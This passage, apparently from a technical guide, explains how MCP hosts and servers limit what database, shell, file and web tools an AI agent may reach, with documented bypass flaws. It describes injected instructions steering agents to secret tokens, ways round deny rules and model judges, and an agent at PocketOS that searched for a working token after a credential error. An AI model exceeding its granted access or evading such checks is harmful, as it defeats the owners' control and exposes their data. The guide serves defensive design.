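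When a user lacks the right database roles, the reference suggests granting more with the `update_user` tool, and its example is `cloudsqlsuperuser`, a very powerful role. If that tool is set to "allow" and the agent is working for someone who is allowed to manage users, the agent could respond to a refused query by giving more privileges to the account that was supposed to limit it. The agent at PocketOS did something similar when it hit a credential error and looked for a token that worked. The shop should keep `update_user` on "deny" for the support agent, or sign the agent in as someone who cannot manage users.

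In most of these designs, the MCP server is a separate program with its own copy of the credential. *Access MySQL over MCP with vsql-mcp* (Levin, 2026) describes an extension that puts the server inside VillageSQL, a version of MySQL. An administrator then uses database settings to control what an agent may see and do, and the credential can leak from one fewer place.

### Permissions for each operation

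SQLite and DuckDB are database engines that run inside another program, and they have no user accounts like those in Postgres. An MCP server for them therefore has to apply the limit itself, but it can do so without guessing from the query's text.

SQLite has a hook called an authorizer, which lets the surrounding program permit or deny each operation in a statement while SQLite prepares the statement. The server documented in Docs.rs' *mcp-server-sqlite* checks each operation against a list of rules and rejects the whole statement if any operation breaks one. The engine that parses the query for these checks also runs it, so the query can't be interpreted one way when checked and another when run. The checks also cover indirect operations, such as a change that a trigger (a rule that runs when data changes) makes in a second table.

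A rule can name a kind of operation, a table, a column or a function. If the shop kept its data in SQLite, it could start the server like this:

```bash
mcp-server-sqlite --database ./shop.db \
  --preset deny-everything \
  --allow Select --allow Transaction \
  --allow "Read(orders.id)" \
  --allow "Read(orders.status)" \
  --allow "Read(tickets)"
```

One approval of the server's `execute` tool then permits any query over all the tickets and two columns of the orders table. The agent cannot count orders because the shop has not permitted the counting function. The developer would have to add it.

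The default preset is `read-only`, which permits reads of every table. The shop could keep it and add one rule that denies access to the token table. When rules conflict, the more specific one applies, and a denial takes precedence if they are equally specific, so the agent could not read the tokens. But if the shop later adds a table of staff salaries, the agent can read it under `read-only` and not under `deny-everything`. The stricter preset follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which bases access on permission rather than exclusion.

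The DuckDB server has coarser controls. According to DuckDB MCP's *Security Guide*, the tool for changing data is off by default. An administrator who turns it on can separately permit changes to rows and changes to table structure. Loading program libraries, attaching other databases and changing settings each stay off until someone enables them. These switches apply to kinds of statement, not to individual tables. If the shop permits changes to rows so that the agent can mark an order as refunded, the agent can also overwrite a token.

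Defaults differ between servers, and even a server's maker can misstate them. DBHub, a server for several kinds of database, can write until the administrator sets read-only mode for each tool. *What is a Database MCP Server?* (Adela, 2026), an article from DBHub's maker, Bytebase, corrected an earlier version that called DBHub read-only by default.

### Fixed queries

All the versions so far let the model write the query. The developer can instead write it in advance and leave the model to fill in the values. DuckDB MCP's guide recommends this over the general query tool, which an administrator can switch off. An example tool in the guide returns the number of products and their average price in each category. It takes no arguments, so every call runs the same query.

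Bogliolo (2026), in *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection*, presents a framework called MCP Blueprint, in which a tool consists of a short definition and a file of SQL. One of its real tools, `film_stock`, takes a film's title and optionally a store number, and returns the number of copies at each store. In the same format, the shop's order tool could look like this:

```yaml
name: get_order
description: Return the status and dispatch date of one order.
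parameters:
  order_id:
    type: integer
    required: true
    description: The order number given by the customer.
sql: ../sql/get_order.sql
```

The SQL file contains the query:

```sql
SELECT id, status, shipped_on
FROM order_status
WHERE id = %(order_id)s;
```

The shop's first definition accepted any string. The type is now `integer`, so the server can reject anything that is not a number. The marker in the last line is a placeholder for the value. The database receives the query and the value separately and treats the value as data, whatever it contains.

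Without that separation, a narrow tool can turn into a generic one. A server that pastes the order number into the text of the query may run whatever SQL somebody supplies instead of a number, and the employee would have approved a tool called `get_order`. This was the third kind of failure in Hildebrand's July series. Akamai found unsanitised input in SQL queries and missing authentication when it examined servers for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's database service. Missing authentication makes consent irrelevant, because a stranger who can connect to the server directly never passes through the employee's host.

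The administrator gives the refund tool its own role, which can run only the refund function, and revokes permission to run that function from everyone else. The server then holds two credentials and chooses between them according to the tool, which Hardy's compiler could not do. An injection that reaches `get_order` can't issue a refund because that tool's credential doesn't permit it.

How much data a fixed query can expose still depends on how the developer wrote it. `film_stock` accepts part of a title and returns up to 50 rows, which is convenient and harmless for a list of films. But a customer search that accepts part of a name would let the agent collect many customers' details in a few calls. The shop might also limit calls per hour to stop an agent from trying every order number with `get_order`.

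If customers talk to the agent directly, the server should restrict each customer to their own orders. Vivek advises taking the customer's identity from the authenticated session and never from an argument that the model fills in. The server can store the identity in a setting that lasts for one transaction, and row-level security then uses it to filter rows. This works well with fixed queries but is weaker with free-form SQL, because the model's query may be able to change the setting.

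| Version of the shop's server | What one approval permits | Secret tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `execute_sql`, full account | reading, changing or deleting anything | exposed |
| `execute_sql` with a text check, full account | reading anything, plus any change the check misses | exposed |
| `execute_sql` in a read-only transaction that holds, full account | reading anything | exposed |
| `execute_sql`, role limited to two tables | reading all orders and tickets in full | out of reach |
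| `execute_sql`, role limited to the view and the tickets | reading the status and dispatch date of all orders, and all tickets | out of reach |
| `get_order`, same role | reading the status and dispatch date of any order, one per call | out of reach |
| `get_order`, filtered by signed-in customer | reading the status and dispatch date of that customer's orders | out of reach |

In the fourth row, the tool stays the same but the account changes, and the agent can no longer read the tokens. Fixed queries alone would also have kept the tokens from the agent, as long as the server had no injection flaw. If the server uses both the new account and fixed queries, a mistake in one does not expose the tokens.

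### Whether agents do better with fixed queries

Fixed queries would be a poor choice if the agent answered fewer questions correctly with them. Bogliolo tested whether it did, using Sakila, a sample database for a film rental business. Four small language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, attempted 17 tasks, such as checking whether a customer has overdue rentals and recommending a film she has not seen. They ran each task three times with each of three servers.

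The first server offered only `execute_sql`, and the prompt described the six relevant tables. The second offered five tools designed around the business, including `film_stock` and a summary of a customer's account. The third resembled a developer's first attempt, with four minimally described tools that mostly looked up records in one table. A program scored each run from 0 to 1 by comparing it with correct answers from the database.

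| | Free SQL | Designed tools | Thin tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.666 | 0.939 | 0.605 |
| Runs with everything correct | 33% | 85% | 31% |
| Tokens used per correct answer | 11,858 | 3,582 | 9,372 |
| Seconds per correct answer | 51.9 | 5.2 | 20.7 |

(Tokens are the units of text a model processes, not the shop's secrets.) Switching from free SQL to designed tools raised each model's score by at least about 0.22 points. The weakest model gained the most, rising from 0.583 to 0.929. On the simplest tasks, such as recommending two films with a given rating, free SQL did as well as the designed tools.

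Business rules explain part of the gap. Finding overdue rentals requires adding the permitted rental period to the rental date and comparing the result with today's date. Models that wrote their own SQL often checked only whether the customer had returned the film. The developer of the designed tool had written the full rule into the query once. With the thin tools, the model still had to apply the rule itself and could no longer work around the tools' limits. Three of the four models scored lower with the thin tools than with free SQL.

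The shop may have the same problem, because `get_order` and `list_tickets` look rather like thin tools. They limit what the agent can reach but do little to help it work out, for example, whether an order is late. The developer would do better to include a "late" field in the query than to leave that to the model.

The experiment probably overstates the advantage of designed tools. Bogliolo developed the tools and the scoring rules on the same 17 tasks used to test them, but real customers will ask things the developer didn't expect. Some checks of how the model used its tools applied only to the two servers with several tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable. All the models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which date from 2024 and are far behind current models.

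Stronger models write much better SQL. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) tested thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the database of ALeRCE, a system that classifies changing objects in the sky. In one comparison, letting the model correct its own query raised the score for returning the right rows from 0.84 to 0.94, or from 0.94 to 0.97 when the model built the query step by step. The two studies used different databases and scores, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But a current model would probably close much of the accuracy gap in Bogliolo's study, so for a team using one, the main reason to choose fixed queries is that they limit what the model can reach. The accuracy gain from fixed queries matters more to a team running a small model on its own computer.

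### The case for free SQL

Suppose a supplier recalls a lamp, and the shop's owner wants to know which customers have bought one since March and are still waiting for a reply to a ticket about it. If no fixed query covers this, the owner has to wait for a developer to write and review a new one, whereas an agent with free SQL can answer in a minute. The developer must also check the fixed queries whenever the tables change, while a model that writes its own SQL can read the new structure and adjust. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) also notes that exposing data in ready-made form can make it awkward to express queries that combine or total many records.

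In some work, nearly every question is new. *Thucy* (2025) describes a research system that checks claims, which cannot be known in advance, against relational databases. Its developers used Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, a framework for defining database tools, and chose its ready-made tool types for running arbitrary SQL on Postgres and MySQL. Datadog Security Labs observe that an ordinary web application would never let its users write SQL, but accept that "we often need more open-ended tools" for agents.

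Bogliolo accepts free-form SQL for low-stakes exploration by expert analysts, and expects fixed tools to cover about 95% of routine business requests, though that figure is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. Bogliolo would have an engineer write a new tool for each remaining request, so the set would grow with use. The drawback is that the host has to describe every tool to the model.

The shop can offer both kinds of access under different credentials, as Bogliolo suggests. The employee who answers tickets gets `get_order`, `list_tickets` and `refund_order`. The owner, who asks about recalls, gets `execute_sql` in a separate setup, with a role that can read orders and tickets but not tokens. For experiments, Neon, another Postgres host, recommends a development copy with sample or anonymised data, as Supabase does. The owner can allow every query on that copy without reading it, but a copy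 of last month's orders can't show who is still waiting for a reply today.

The separation has to be complete. Datasette, Willison's program for publishing databases on the web, has a permission for running arbitrary SQL that is separate from its table permissions. Willison advises administrators to disable the SQL permission on any database that mixes public and private tables, because a user who can write SQL can read the private ones regardless of the table permissions. The same would happen at the shop if the owner's and the employee's setups shared one powerful account and differed only in their lists of tools.

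Arbitrary SQL run under a restricted role is still easier to contain than arbitrary code. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an agent that writes both SQL and Python to analyse data, and concludes that the Python needs a sandbox more than the SQL does. SQL is a specialised language with fewer ways to do harm, and the database can check each query against the user's access rights.

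## Shell tools: what hosts let users approve

A shell is a program that runs text commands, and a shell tool lets the model write them. Suppose the shop's developer uses a coding agent to work on the shop's website. The agent has to run the tests and record its changes with Git, a program that tracks versions of code. It should not run `git push`, which uploads the changes to the team's shared copy of the code. A single shell tool can do all three and far more because, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, a shell command "can do anything your user account can do".

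Two statements were enough to create a weaker role for the database, but a personal account on a laptop is much harder to weaken because the developer needs it for everything else. The account can also often read credentials for other services, like the token that the agent at PocketOS found. Apart from offering sandboxes, host makers have therefore worked mainly on the other half of the formula, the set of arguments that one approval covers.

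### Shell tools on the public internet

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched for MCP servers on the public internet. Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including logs of website certificates, package registries, directories of MCP servers and internet-scanning services, and used a program to try to open an MCP connection to each one. Four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, with up to 4,110 candidates each, confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla actively tested 414 of them, mostly by calling their tools with trial inputs and watching how they responded.

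Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Some of the 380 asked for a fixed token or a key instead, although the paper in places treats 91.8% as the share of servers without any authentication. In the only run that counted servers whose tools anyone could call without a credential, there were 106 out of 464 (23%). The 91.8% probably overstates even the share without OAuth, because servers that rejected the first connection for lack of a credential were never tested.

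Padilla also counted 687 shell tools that required no authentication. They come from the full set of 640 servers, although one sentence in the paper seems to assign them to the 414 tested servers. One server can offer several such tools. Padilla identified them mainly by names and descriptions that resembled `run_command`, `exec` or a terminal, so some of the 687 may accept only a few fixed commands.

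The paper's severity ratings give a better idea of how many servers are involved. Padilla equates the highest rating with shell execution open to anyone. Roughly one in ten servers had that rating (41 of 464 on 21 July and 35 of 296 three days later). If both counts are right, a fairly small group of servers offers most of the shell tools. After three days, 22% of the servers with the highest rating had disappeared, compared with 42% of all servers, and Padilla suspects that people rely on them for real work.

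Some tools act as a shell by accident. Padilla's program found signs of command injection on 38 of the 414 servers. In command injection, a tool's argument ends up inside a shell command or database query. Another 29 servers showed signs of server-side request forgery, in which a caller gets the server to contact an address the caller could not reach. These counts are estimates, and Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds by hand.

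One confirmed case involved a document-processing server whose `fetch_url` tool accepted any web address. Padilla gave it the internal address where a cloud provider's machines get their credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, and Padilla concluded that the server could reach the credentials. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a slow connection failure would look much the same, and Padilla did not retrieve any content. The server now accepts only addresses on approved sites.

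A scan of the internet cannot find local servers, which Padilla acknowledges may be the majority. Authentication matters less for them because strangers cannot connect, but the user's own agent can, and a shell tool on a local server normally runs with the full permissions of the user's account. The limit on such a tool depends on what the host lets the user approve.

### A built-in shell and an MCP shell

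Most coding agents come with a shell tool of their own. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's agent for the terminal, the shop's developer could set the right limit with two options:

```bash
copilot --allow-tool='shell(git:*)' --deny-tool='shell(git push)'
```

The agent can now run Git commands without asking, but it cannot run `git push`. Any other command that could change something still requires approval. A denial overrides an allowance, even if the developer has allowed everything else. Rules that match families of commands arrived in October 2025, and GitHub (2025) gave the example of allowing any of a project's test scripts.

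Now suppose the same shell comes from an MCP server called `shop-tools`, as a tool named `run_command`. In the rule format that GitHub's *Command-line commands* sets out, the brackets after `shell` contain a command, but the brackets after a server's name contain the name of a tool. The narrowest rule that allows the tool is therefore this one:

```bash
copilot --allow-tool='shop-tools(run_command)'
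```

Allowing `run_command` permits every command, including `git push`. The developer can leave the tool on "ask" and read each command, or allow it and lose the limit on what the agent can run. If the agent also has a built-in shell where `git push` is denied, allowing `run_command` lets it push through the MCP tool instead. The Supabase server had the same problem because several of its tools run SQL.

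Claude Code makes the same distinction, with one exception. A developer can allow particular commands in the built-in shell, with a rule such as `Bash(git commit *)`, but an allow rule for MCP can only name a server, a tool or a group of tools, such as those on the GitHub server whose names begin with `get_`. The exception is that a deny rule can match an argument of an MCP tool, though the developer has to pass the rule on the command line because Claude Code skips it in a settings file. Anthropic doesn't offer an equivalent allow rule because, it says, one argument's value "wouldn't establish that the call is safe overall".

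Even that deny rule is weak for a shell, because it compares the argument with a fixed value or a simple pattern. Claude Code ignores such rules for its own shell because a compound command, which joins several commands in one line, could bypass them.

In Anthropic's own products, the permission rules for a shell command depend on which tool runs it. In Cowork, a mode of the Claude desktop app, the agent runs shell commands through an MCP tool called `mcp__workspace__bash`. If an administrator denies the whole Bash tool, Claude Code also blocks the Cowork version. But it never applies Bash allow rules to that version, so a developer who has allowed `npm test` (the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests) can't rely on that rule in Cowork. This is cautious, but the developer has to answer more prompts.

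In Visual Studio Code, too, the agent uses one tool for every terminal command. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that the editor checks each command separately so that users don't have to approve that tool without limits. When prompted, users can approve the exact command or a suggested prefix, such as `npm run build`. For MCP, saved approvals cover either individual tools or all of a server's tools.

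| Host | Its own shell | A shell tool from an MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | exact command or pattern, to allow, ask or deny | tool or server name; arguments only in a deny rule given on the command line |
| VS Code with Copilot | exact command or prefix, with finer patterns in the settings | tool or server name |
| Copilot CLI | command or family of commands, to allow or deny | tool or server name |

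A likely reason for the difference is that a host is built to handle its own shell tool's input format, so it can split a Bash command into parts and compare each part with the rules. An MCP tool's schema may describe its argument only as a string, which could be Bash, PowerShell, Python or an order number. The command may also run on another machine, where the host's information about the developer's folders does not apply.

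The simplest remedy is to deny the MCP shell and let the agent use the built-in one. If the commands have to run on the server's machine, the server's developer can replace `run_command` with narrow tools such as `run_tests` and `commit_changes`, and offer no tool that pushes. All three hosts can then enforce the limit by tool name.

Failing that, a Claude Code user can write a hook, a small program that the host runs before each tool call. A hook can inspect the arguments of an MCP call and then allow it, deny it or force a prompt. But the user has to write the check, and it has the same problem as the checks in the SQL servers that searched queries for forbidden words.

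Consent by name also fails when two things share a name. Copilot CLI writes its rules for MCP servers in the same form as its rules for built-in permission types, such as `shell` and `memory`. If a server had the same name as one of these types, approving that server's tools for a session or a project also approved Copilot's own requests of that type, including shell commands. GitHub fixed this on 26 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes GitHub's notes.

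### What the host remembers

When Claude Code asks for approval to run `npm test`, it also offers to stop asking about `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. If the developer accepts, Claude Code saves the rule in a settings file for the current repository and applies it in every later session there. For a compound command, it saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five rules. It offers a lasting approval only if the prompt can show everything the approval would allow.

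That test is sensible for a command but much less useful for an MCP shell, because an option that names `run_command` technically shows everything but gives the user almost no information.

The hosts differ in how far a saved approval extends:

- Copilot CLI can save an approval for the current repository, or for the current folder if there is no repository. A permanently approved web domain applies everywhere.
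- Claude Code keeps approved commands for the repository, but approvals to edit files expire with the session.
- VS Code offers the session or "always". An option to limit an approval to one workspace survives only in an older version of its agent, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027.

VS Code saves an "Always" approval in the user's settings, so it applies to other projects too. `npm run build` runs whatever build script the current project defines, so a developer who always allows it for the shop's website also allows it for a project they later download from a stranger.

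Users sometimes approve commands they have not read. Since January 2026, approving a request for the session in Copilot CLI also approves other requests of the same type that are already waiting (GitHub, 2026). This saves time when an agent does several things at once, but the user may have read only the first request. Until late November, shell prompts in some editors connected to Copilot CLI showed a description of the command instead of the command itself. Users had to trust that description when they approved the command, which considerably weakens per-call consent.

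Users can also switch the prompts off with `--yolo` in Copilot CLI, "Allow all" in VS Code, or a mode in Claude Code that skips permission prompts. VS Code always uses "Allow all" when the agent works in a worktree, a second working copy of the project's files. The copy protects the original files from careless edits, but a command that runs there without a sandbox can still use the developer's credentials.

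### Permitted programs that run other programs

A rule that approves `npm test` can allow more than it appears to, because the command runs a script defined by the project, and a coding agent normally has permission to edit the project's files. The same approved command can therefore do something different later. The formula for the reach of an approval assumes that a call's argument determines its effects, which is roughly true of `get_order`. A shell command's effects also depend on the files it uses, so approving a short command can have a very large reach.

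Other programs run whatever command follows their name. `devbox run`, for example, runs it in a prepared environment. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing `devbox run *` allows any command, including one that deletes the whole folder. It recommends a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`.

Claude Code recognises a few simple wrappers, such as `timeout`, and checks the command inside them. A general rule allowing `find`, which searches for files, does not cover the forms that delete files or run other programs. Claude Code runs a compound command without a prompt only if every part of it has permission.

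Even a host's maker can misjudge what a rule allows. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included `Bash(git * main)` in a sample list of allowed commands, to permit Git operations on the main branch. But the asterisk also matches any options placed before the operation, including one that can make Git run another program. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules of this form.

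GitHub's documentation has a similar slip. It gives a set of options that allows all Git commands except `git push`, and states that an agent restricted this way can't reach the internet. But those options also allow `git fetch`, which downloads changes from a remote server.

Deny rules can miss commands that the user meant to block. Claude Code compares the rule with the command text that the model wrote, so a rule against `git push` stops only the usual form of that command. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", and Microsoft calls automatic approval of terminal commands a best-effort convenience. In VS Code, a rule set to `false` requires the user's approval but doesn't block the command, and Copilot may approve a command it classifies as read-only before checking the rule.

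Copilot CLI also tries to limit which folders a command can use. GitHub's *Configure Copilot CLI* says it does this by picking out the parts of the command that look like file paths, and warns that the method has limits. A script can open a file whose path doesn't appear in the command.

Command rules are still worth having. Like the text checks on SQL, they catch honest mistakes but are much weaker against an agent that follows an attacker's instructions or tries another form of the command after the first fails. To keep such an agent from pushing, the developer can give it a Git server account without push permission, the counterpart of the `support_reader` role.

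### Remembering only the exact command

GitLab, which hosts code and sells an AI assistant called Duo, started from a stricter rule. Users had complained that Duo kept asking about the same commands while they tested and debugged. The plan in GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals* divides tools into safe and dangerous ones. Approving a safe tool, such as one that reads a file, covers all its uses for the session, while approving a dangerous tool, such as `runCommand` or `deleteFile`, covers only later calls with exactly the same arguments.

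GitLab compares tool calls by storing a hash, a short code computed from the call. Any change to the call produces a different hash and therefore a new prompt. If a developer approves `npm install`, Duo can run `npm install` again, but it needs new approval to install a named package.

The main advantage is that the host does not need to understand the argument. A hash works equally well for Bash, SQL or a list of values, so a host could apply this rule to any MCP tool today. If the developer in the Supabase demonstration had approved only the exact query that read the tickets, the host would have shown a prompt before running the query for the tokens. Users also have the chance to read everything that will later run without a prompt, which they don't have when they approve a prefix or a tool name.

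The drawback is that agents seldom repeat a call exactly. Remembering approval for a test command helps because agents run the same one often. But approval for a query about order 1042 doesn't cover the same query about order 1043, and an agent rarely writes the same contents to the same file twice. The user of a SQL tool would see almost as many prompts as with per-call consent, and people refuse few of the prompts they see.

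GitLab has since relaxed the rule by adding wildcard approvals, which can cover every `npm` command for a session, and it is working on a mode in which Duo calls tools without asking. Administrators can switch off session approvals. The wildcards bring back the problem of programs that run other programs, but exact matching does not fully avoid it either, because the hash of `npm test` stays the same when somebody changes the test script.

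GitLab first tried keeping approvals in the user's editor, but concluded that this might create vulnerabilities and moved them to its own server. One risk of a local record is that an agent able to edit files could approve its own commands. Claude Code keeps its record in the project's `.claude` folder and protects that folder, so the agent normally can't change it without prompting the user.

### Letting a model judge each call

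VS Code can also reduce the number of prompts with a feature called "Assisted permissions". A language model assesses each tool call, and the user sees a prompt only for calls the model does not approve. Copilot CLI has a feature of the same name, and Claude Code's auto mode works similarly.

A judge of this kind can evaluate the arguments of an MCP tool in any language without a prewritten rule. It can also take the conversation into account. According to GitHub's release notes, the judge in Copilot CLI respects permissions that the user grants or withdraws in the chat. It could therefore approve `git push` after the developer asks for it but block the same command before then, which no pattern can do. In the shop, it could detect that a query on the token table is unrelated to a request for support tickets.

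With a model as the judge, however, users can no longer tell in advance what an approval covers, whereas they can at least read a rule for `git commit`. The shell tool can run any command that the judge might be led to accept, and the same command may run without a prompt one day and trigger one the next. If the judge reads tool results as well as the user's messages, an attacker's text can reach it too.

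Microsoft warns that the assessment can be wrong and gives no error rate. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's classifier, which stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did but missed some of Apollo Research's attacks. Microsoft's judge may do better or worse. For a developer who would otherwise approve the whole shell tool by name, a judge about as good as Anthropic's is a large improvement, but it does not replace using a credential with fewer permissions.

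GitHub was still correcting the judge's behaviour in November 2026. In plan mode, where the agent is supposed to propose a plan before it acts, the judge had approved steps such as installing packages before the user accepted the plan. Copilot CLI now asks the user in those cases. It also requires confirmation when it detects a command that installs a login key or changes the files that control administrator rights, so GitHub has added fixed rules for these actions on top of the judge.

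## File and web-request tools: limits set by path and address

Suppose the shop keeps its invoices as files on the employee's computer and sends parcels through a courier with a tracking website. The agent needs one tool to open the invoices and another to request the tracking pages. If a tool accepts any path or address, a single approval covers every file or site it can reach, as with a shell. But paths and addresses are easier to limit than SQL queries or shell commands, which are programs whose effects a check has to predict. A path or address only names an object, so a server can compare it with a list.

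The MCP project maintains three small servers of this kind. They are reference servers, which show other developers how to build on the protocol.

| Server | Tools | Argument that selects the target | Setting that restricts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | 13, for reading, searching, writing and moving files | `path`, or several paths | a list of allowed directories |
| Git | 12, for inspecting and recording changes to code | `repo_path` | `--repository` |
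| Fetch | 1, for reading a web page | `url` | no list of addresses in version 2025.4.7 |

### What the user can restrict

*Filesystem MCP Server*, the first server's README, lists 13 tools. Nine only read, and the other four create folders and write, edit or move files. An administrator can name the allowed directories when starting the server, and every tool then works only inside them. The server annotates the nine reading tools as read-only and the writing and editing tools as destructive. A host can therefore let the agent read freely and ask the user before the agent overwrites anything.

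These annotations don't distinguish one folder from another. If the allowed directories include both invoices and staff contracts, approving `read_text_file` covers both. A user who wants to treat them differently can run two copies of the server under different names, each with access to one folder. Hosts save approvals by server and tool name, so the user can then allow reading in one folder and have the host ask for approval before reading in the other.

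The Git server's tools are close to the narrow ones that the shop's website developer needed instead of a shell. The agent can stage changes, commit them and switch branches, but it has no tool for pushing. Each tool takes the path of a repository, and the `--repository` option limits the server to one repository. Without that option, according to *mcp-server-git*, the agent can read and change any repository that the server process can reach. The README's sample for Claude Desktop sets the option, but one of its samples for VS Code leaves it out. A developer who copies that VS Code sample gets an unrestricted server, as with Supabase's basic configuration.

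If a user sets `--repository` to a subfolder, the server permits access to the whole repository that contains it, which the user might not expect. A company that keeps all its code in one repository therefore can't use the option to confine an agent to one project.

Fetch has a single tool. Besides the address, its arguments control only how much of the page the model receives and in what form. CERN's copy of the server's package page, *mcp-server-fetch 2025.4.7*, lists no option for specifying permitted sites. One option makes the server ignore `robots.txt`, the file in which a website's owner asks automated programs to stay away from certain pages. That file protects the website, not the person running the agent. Another option sends requests through a proxy, where an administrator could enforce a list of permitted sites.

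### What a path check settles

A list of allowed directories shrinks *A(t)*, as a text check on SQL is meant to. But the effect of a `read_text_file` call is almost entirely predictable, because the call only reads the file at the given path. If the check works, the tool can read only files in the allowed directories, which the user can look through in advance.

Writing is harder to contain because a path check limits which files `write_file` can change but not what the new contents will do. The changed file may be a script that an approved `npm test` command runs. Directories where writing is allowed should therefore not contain scripts that another approved tool runs.

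### Paths that lead somewhere else

A server must determine which file or directory a path refers to before it can check the path against its list. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes two ways the Filesystem server failed to do this. The server followed symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, from inside an allowed directory to files outside it. It also compared the beginnings of paths as text, so it could treat a folder called `invoices-private` as part of an allowed folder called `invoices`. The project fixed both flaws in July 2025.

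The fix is to follow every link first and then compare whole folder names. A server has to do this for every file it opens, not just for the path in the call. Openwall's *Vulnerability report* (2026) describes another file server, whose instructions read "Only these paths are available". The server checked the folder where a search began, but then followed links out of that folder and returned what it found.

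A folder can also change after the check but before the server opens the file, and operating systems differ in how they write paths. AgentKit Works' *Why does the official MCP filesystem server keep breaking on Windows?* (2026) lists four Windows faults in the Filesystem server that were still open in November. Two appear to be security problems. One involves swapping a parent folder, and the other involves a form of Windows path that gets past the check. The remaining two only stop legitimate paths from working. AgentKit Works sells a debugging kit for MCP, so it has an interest in such faults, but it gives the issue number for each.

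The Git server has needed more fixes. GitLab's advisory database describes the first two in this table, and the third comes from NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws.

| Corrected in version | What the server had failed to check |
|---|---|
| 2025.9.25 | where `git_init` created a new repository (the project removed the tool) |
| 2025.12.18 | whether `repo_path` was inside the repository set with `--repository` |
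| 2026.1.14 | whether the files given to `git_add` were inside the repository |
| 2026.10.28 | whether a nested repository kept its data inside the permitted one |

Before the second correction, `--repository` did not restrict tool calls, and nothing in a permission prompt would have revealed this to a user who had set it. The third flaw was in a second path argument. A tool such as `git_add` takes both a repository and a list of files, and checking the repository path does not check the file paths.

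The October flaw came from how Git locates a repository's history. The history is normally in a folder called `.git`, but Git also accepts a file of that name that points to a folder elsewhere. In *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out of its repository*, rulestack (2026) explains that a folder inside the permitted repository could contain such a file. Tool calls on that folder could then read and change a repository outside the boundary. Comparing the call's path with the setting did not catch this, because the path itself was inside the boundary. The server now also checks the directories that Git will use, and refuses a nested repository whose data is outside the boundary.

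This flaw was harder to exploit than the one fixed in December 2025, because an attacker would first need to get such a folder into the permitted repository. Users may not know whether they have the fix, because the README's sample configuration doesn't specify a server version.

The server also had a different kind of flaw. Its `git_diff` tool passed the model's value to Git's command line without sanitizing it, so Git could treat it as an instruction instead of the name of a branch or commit. As in SQL injection, an argument meant only to name an object can become part of a program. An attacker who combined this flaw with the first two in the table could read, delete or overwrite files on the machine, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Shahar Tal, head of the security company Cyata, called the server "the one developers are expected to copy", so its mistakes may well remain in other developers'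 servers after the project has fixed its own code.

Five flaws in a server with twelve tools is a poor record for a limit that sounds simple, so users should not rely on the server's path check alone. Path checks still have an advantage over lists of forbidden SQL words, because each path has a definite destination, and a developer who resolves it correctly has completed that part of the check.

### Limits outside the server

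The operating system can enforce the same limit. Both READMEs show how to run the server in a Docker container, an isolated environment that contains only the files its owner connects. The Filesystem sample connects one folder with full access, another folder as read-only, and a single file. A link inside the container cannot give the server access to any other file on the computer.

A container therefore limits file access the way the `support_reader` role limits database access. It shrinks *P*, so the limit holds even if the server's own check has a flaw. But the limit is only as narrow as the folder the user connects. The Git sample for Claude Desktop connects the user's whole home directory, with a note to replace it.

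### Why the specification gave up Roots

For some time MCP had its own feature, called Roots, through which the client sent the server a list of folders or files to use. In an editor, the root would usually be the project the user had open. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2025) defined roots as "the boundaries of where servers can operate".

The Filesystem server's README recommended Roots over a fixed list of directories. If the client supported Roots, the server requested the client's list and replaced the administrator's directories with it. The client could send a new list at any time without a server restart, which was convenient for someone who moved between projects. But if an administrator had allowed only the invoices folder and the host sent an entire project as its root, the agent could read the whole project.

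The larger problem was that a server could ignore the list of roots, because the protocol does not stop a local server from opening files outside them. Model Context Protocol now describes roots as "informational guidance", not access control. *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) warns that a developer may treat a path as safe because it lies inside a root, although nobody has enforced the boundary.

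The July 2026 specification therefore deprecated Roots. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) tells developers not to adopt the feature in new programs. Existing uses will keep working for at least twelve months, so no version can remove Roots before July 2027. The message that announced changes to the list of roots has already been removed, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. The Git server never requests Roots, even from an older client.

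The specification suggests three alternatives: tool arguments, resource URIs (the addresses under which a server offers data to the host) and the server's own configuration. A path in a tool argument is visible in a permission prompt, which helps with per-call consent. But the model chooses that path, so only a list that the server or the operating system enforces can limit the model. Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots*, a page for TypeScript developers, makes the same point about enforcement: "nothing replaces it".

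Users lose little when the host sets the folder only once, at startup. In one of the Filesystem server's samples for VS Code, the editor fills in the current project's folder when it starts the server, so the limit still changes with the project. The server then has to enforce that limit.

### Requests to internal addresses

Whether a web request succeeds can depend on where it comes from as well as where it goes. Many companies have internal services that answer any computer on the company network, such as an inventory system without a password. An outsider can't connect to them, but a fetch tool running inside the network can. In server-side request forgery, the outsider gets a server inside the network to make the request. This is another case of the confused deputy, in which the attacker borrows the authority that the server has from its position on the network.

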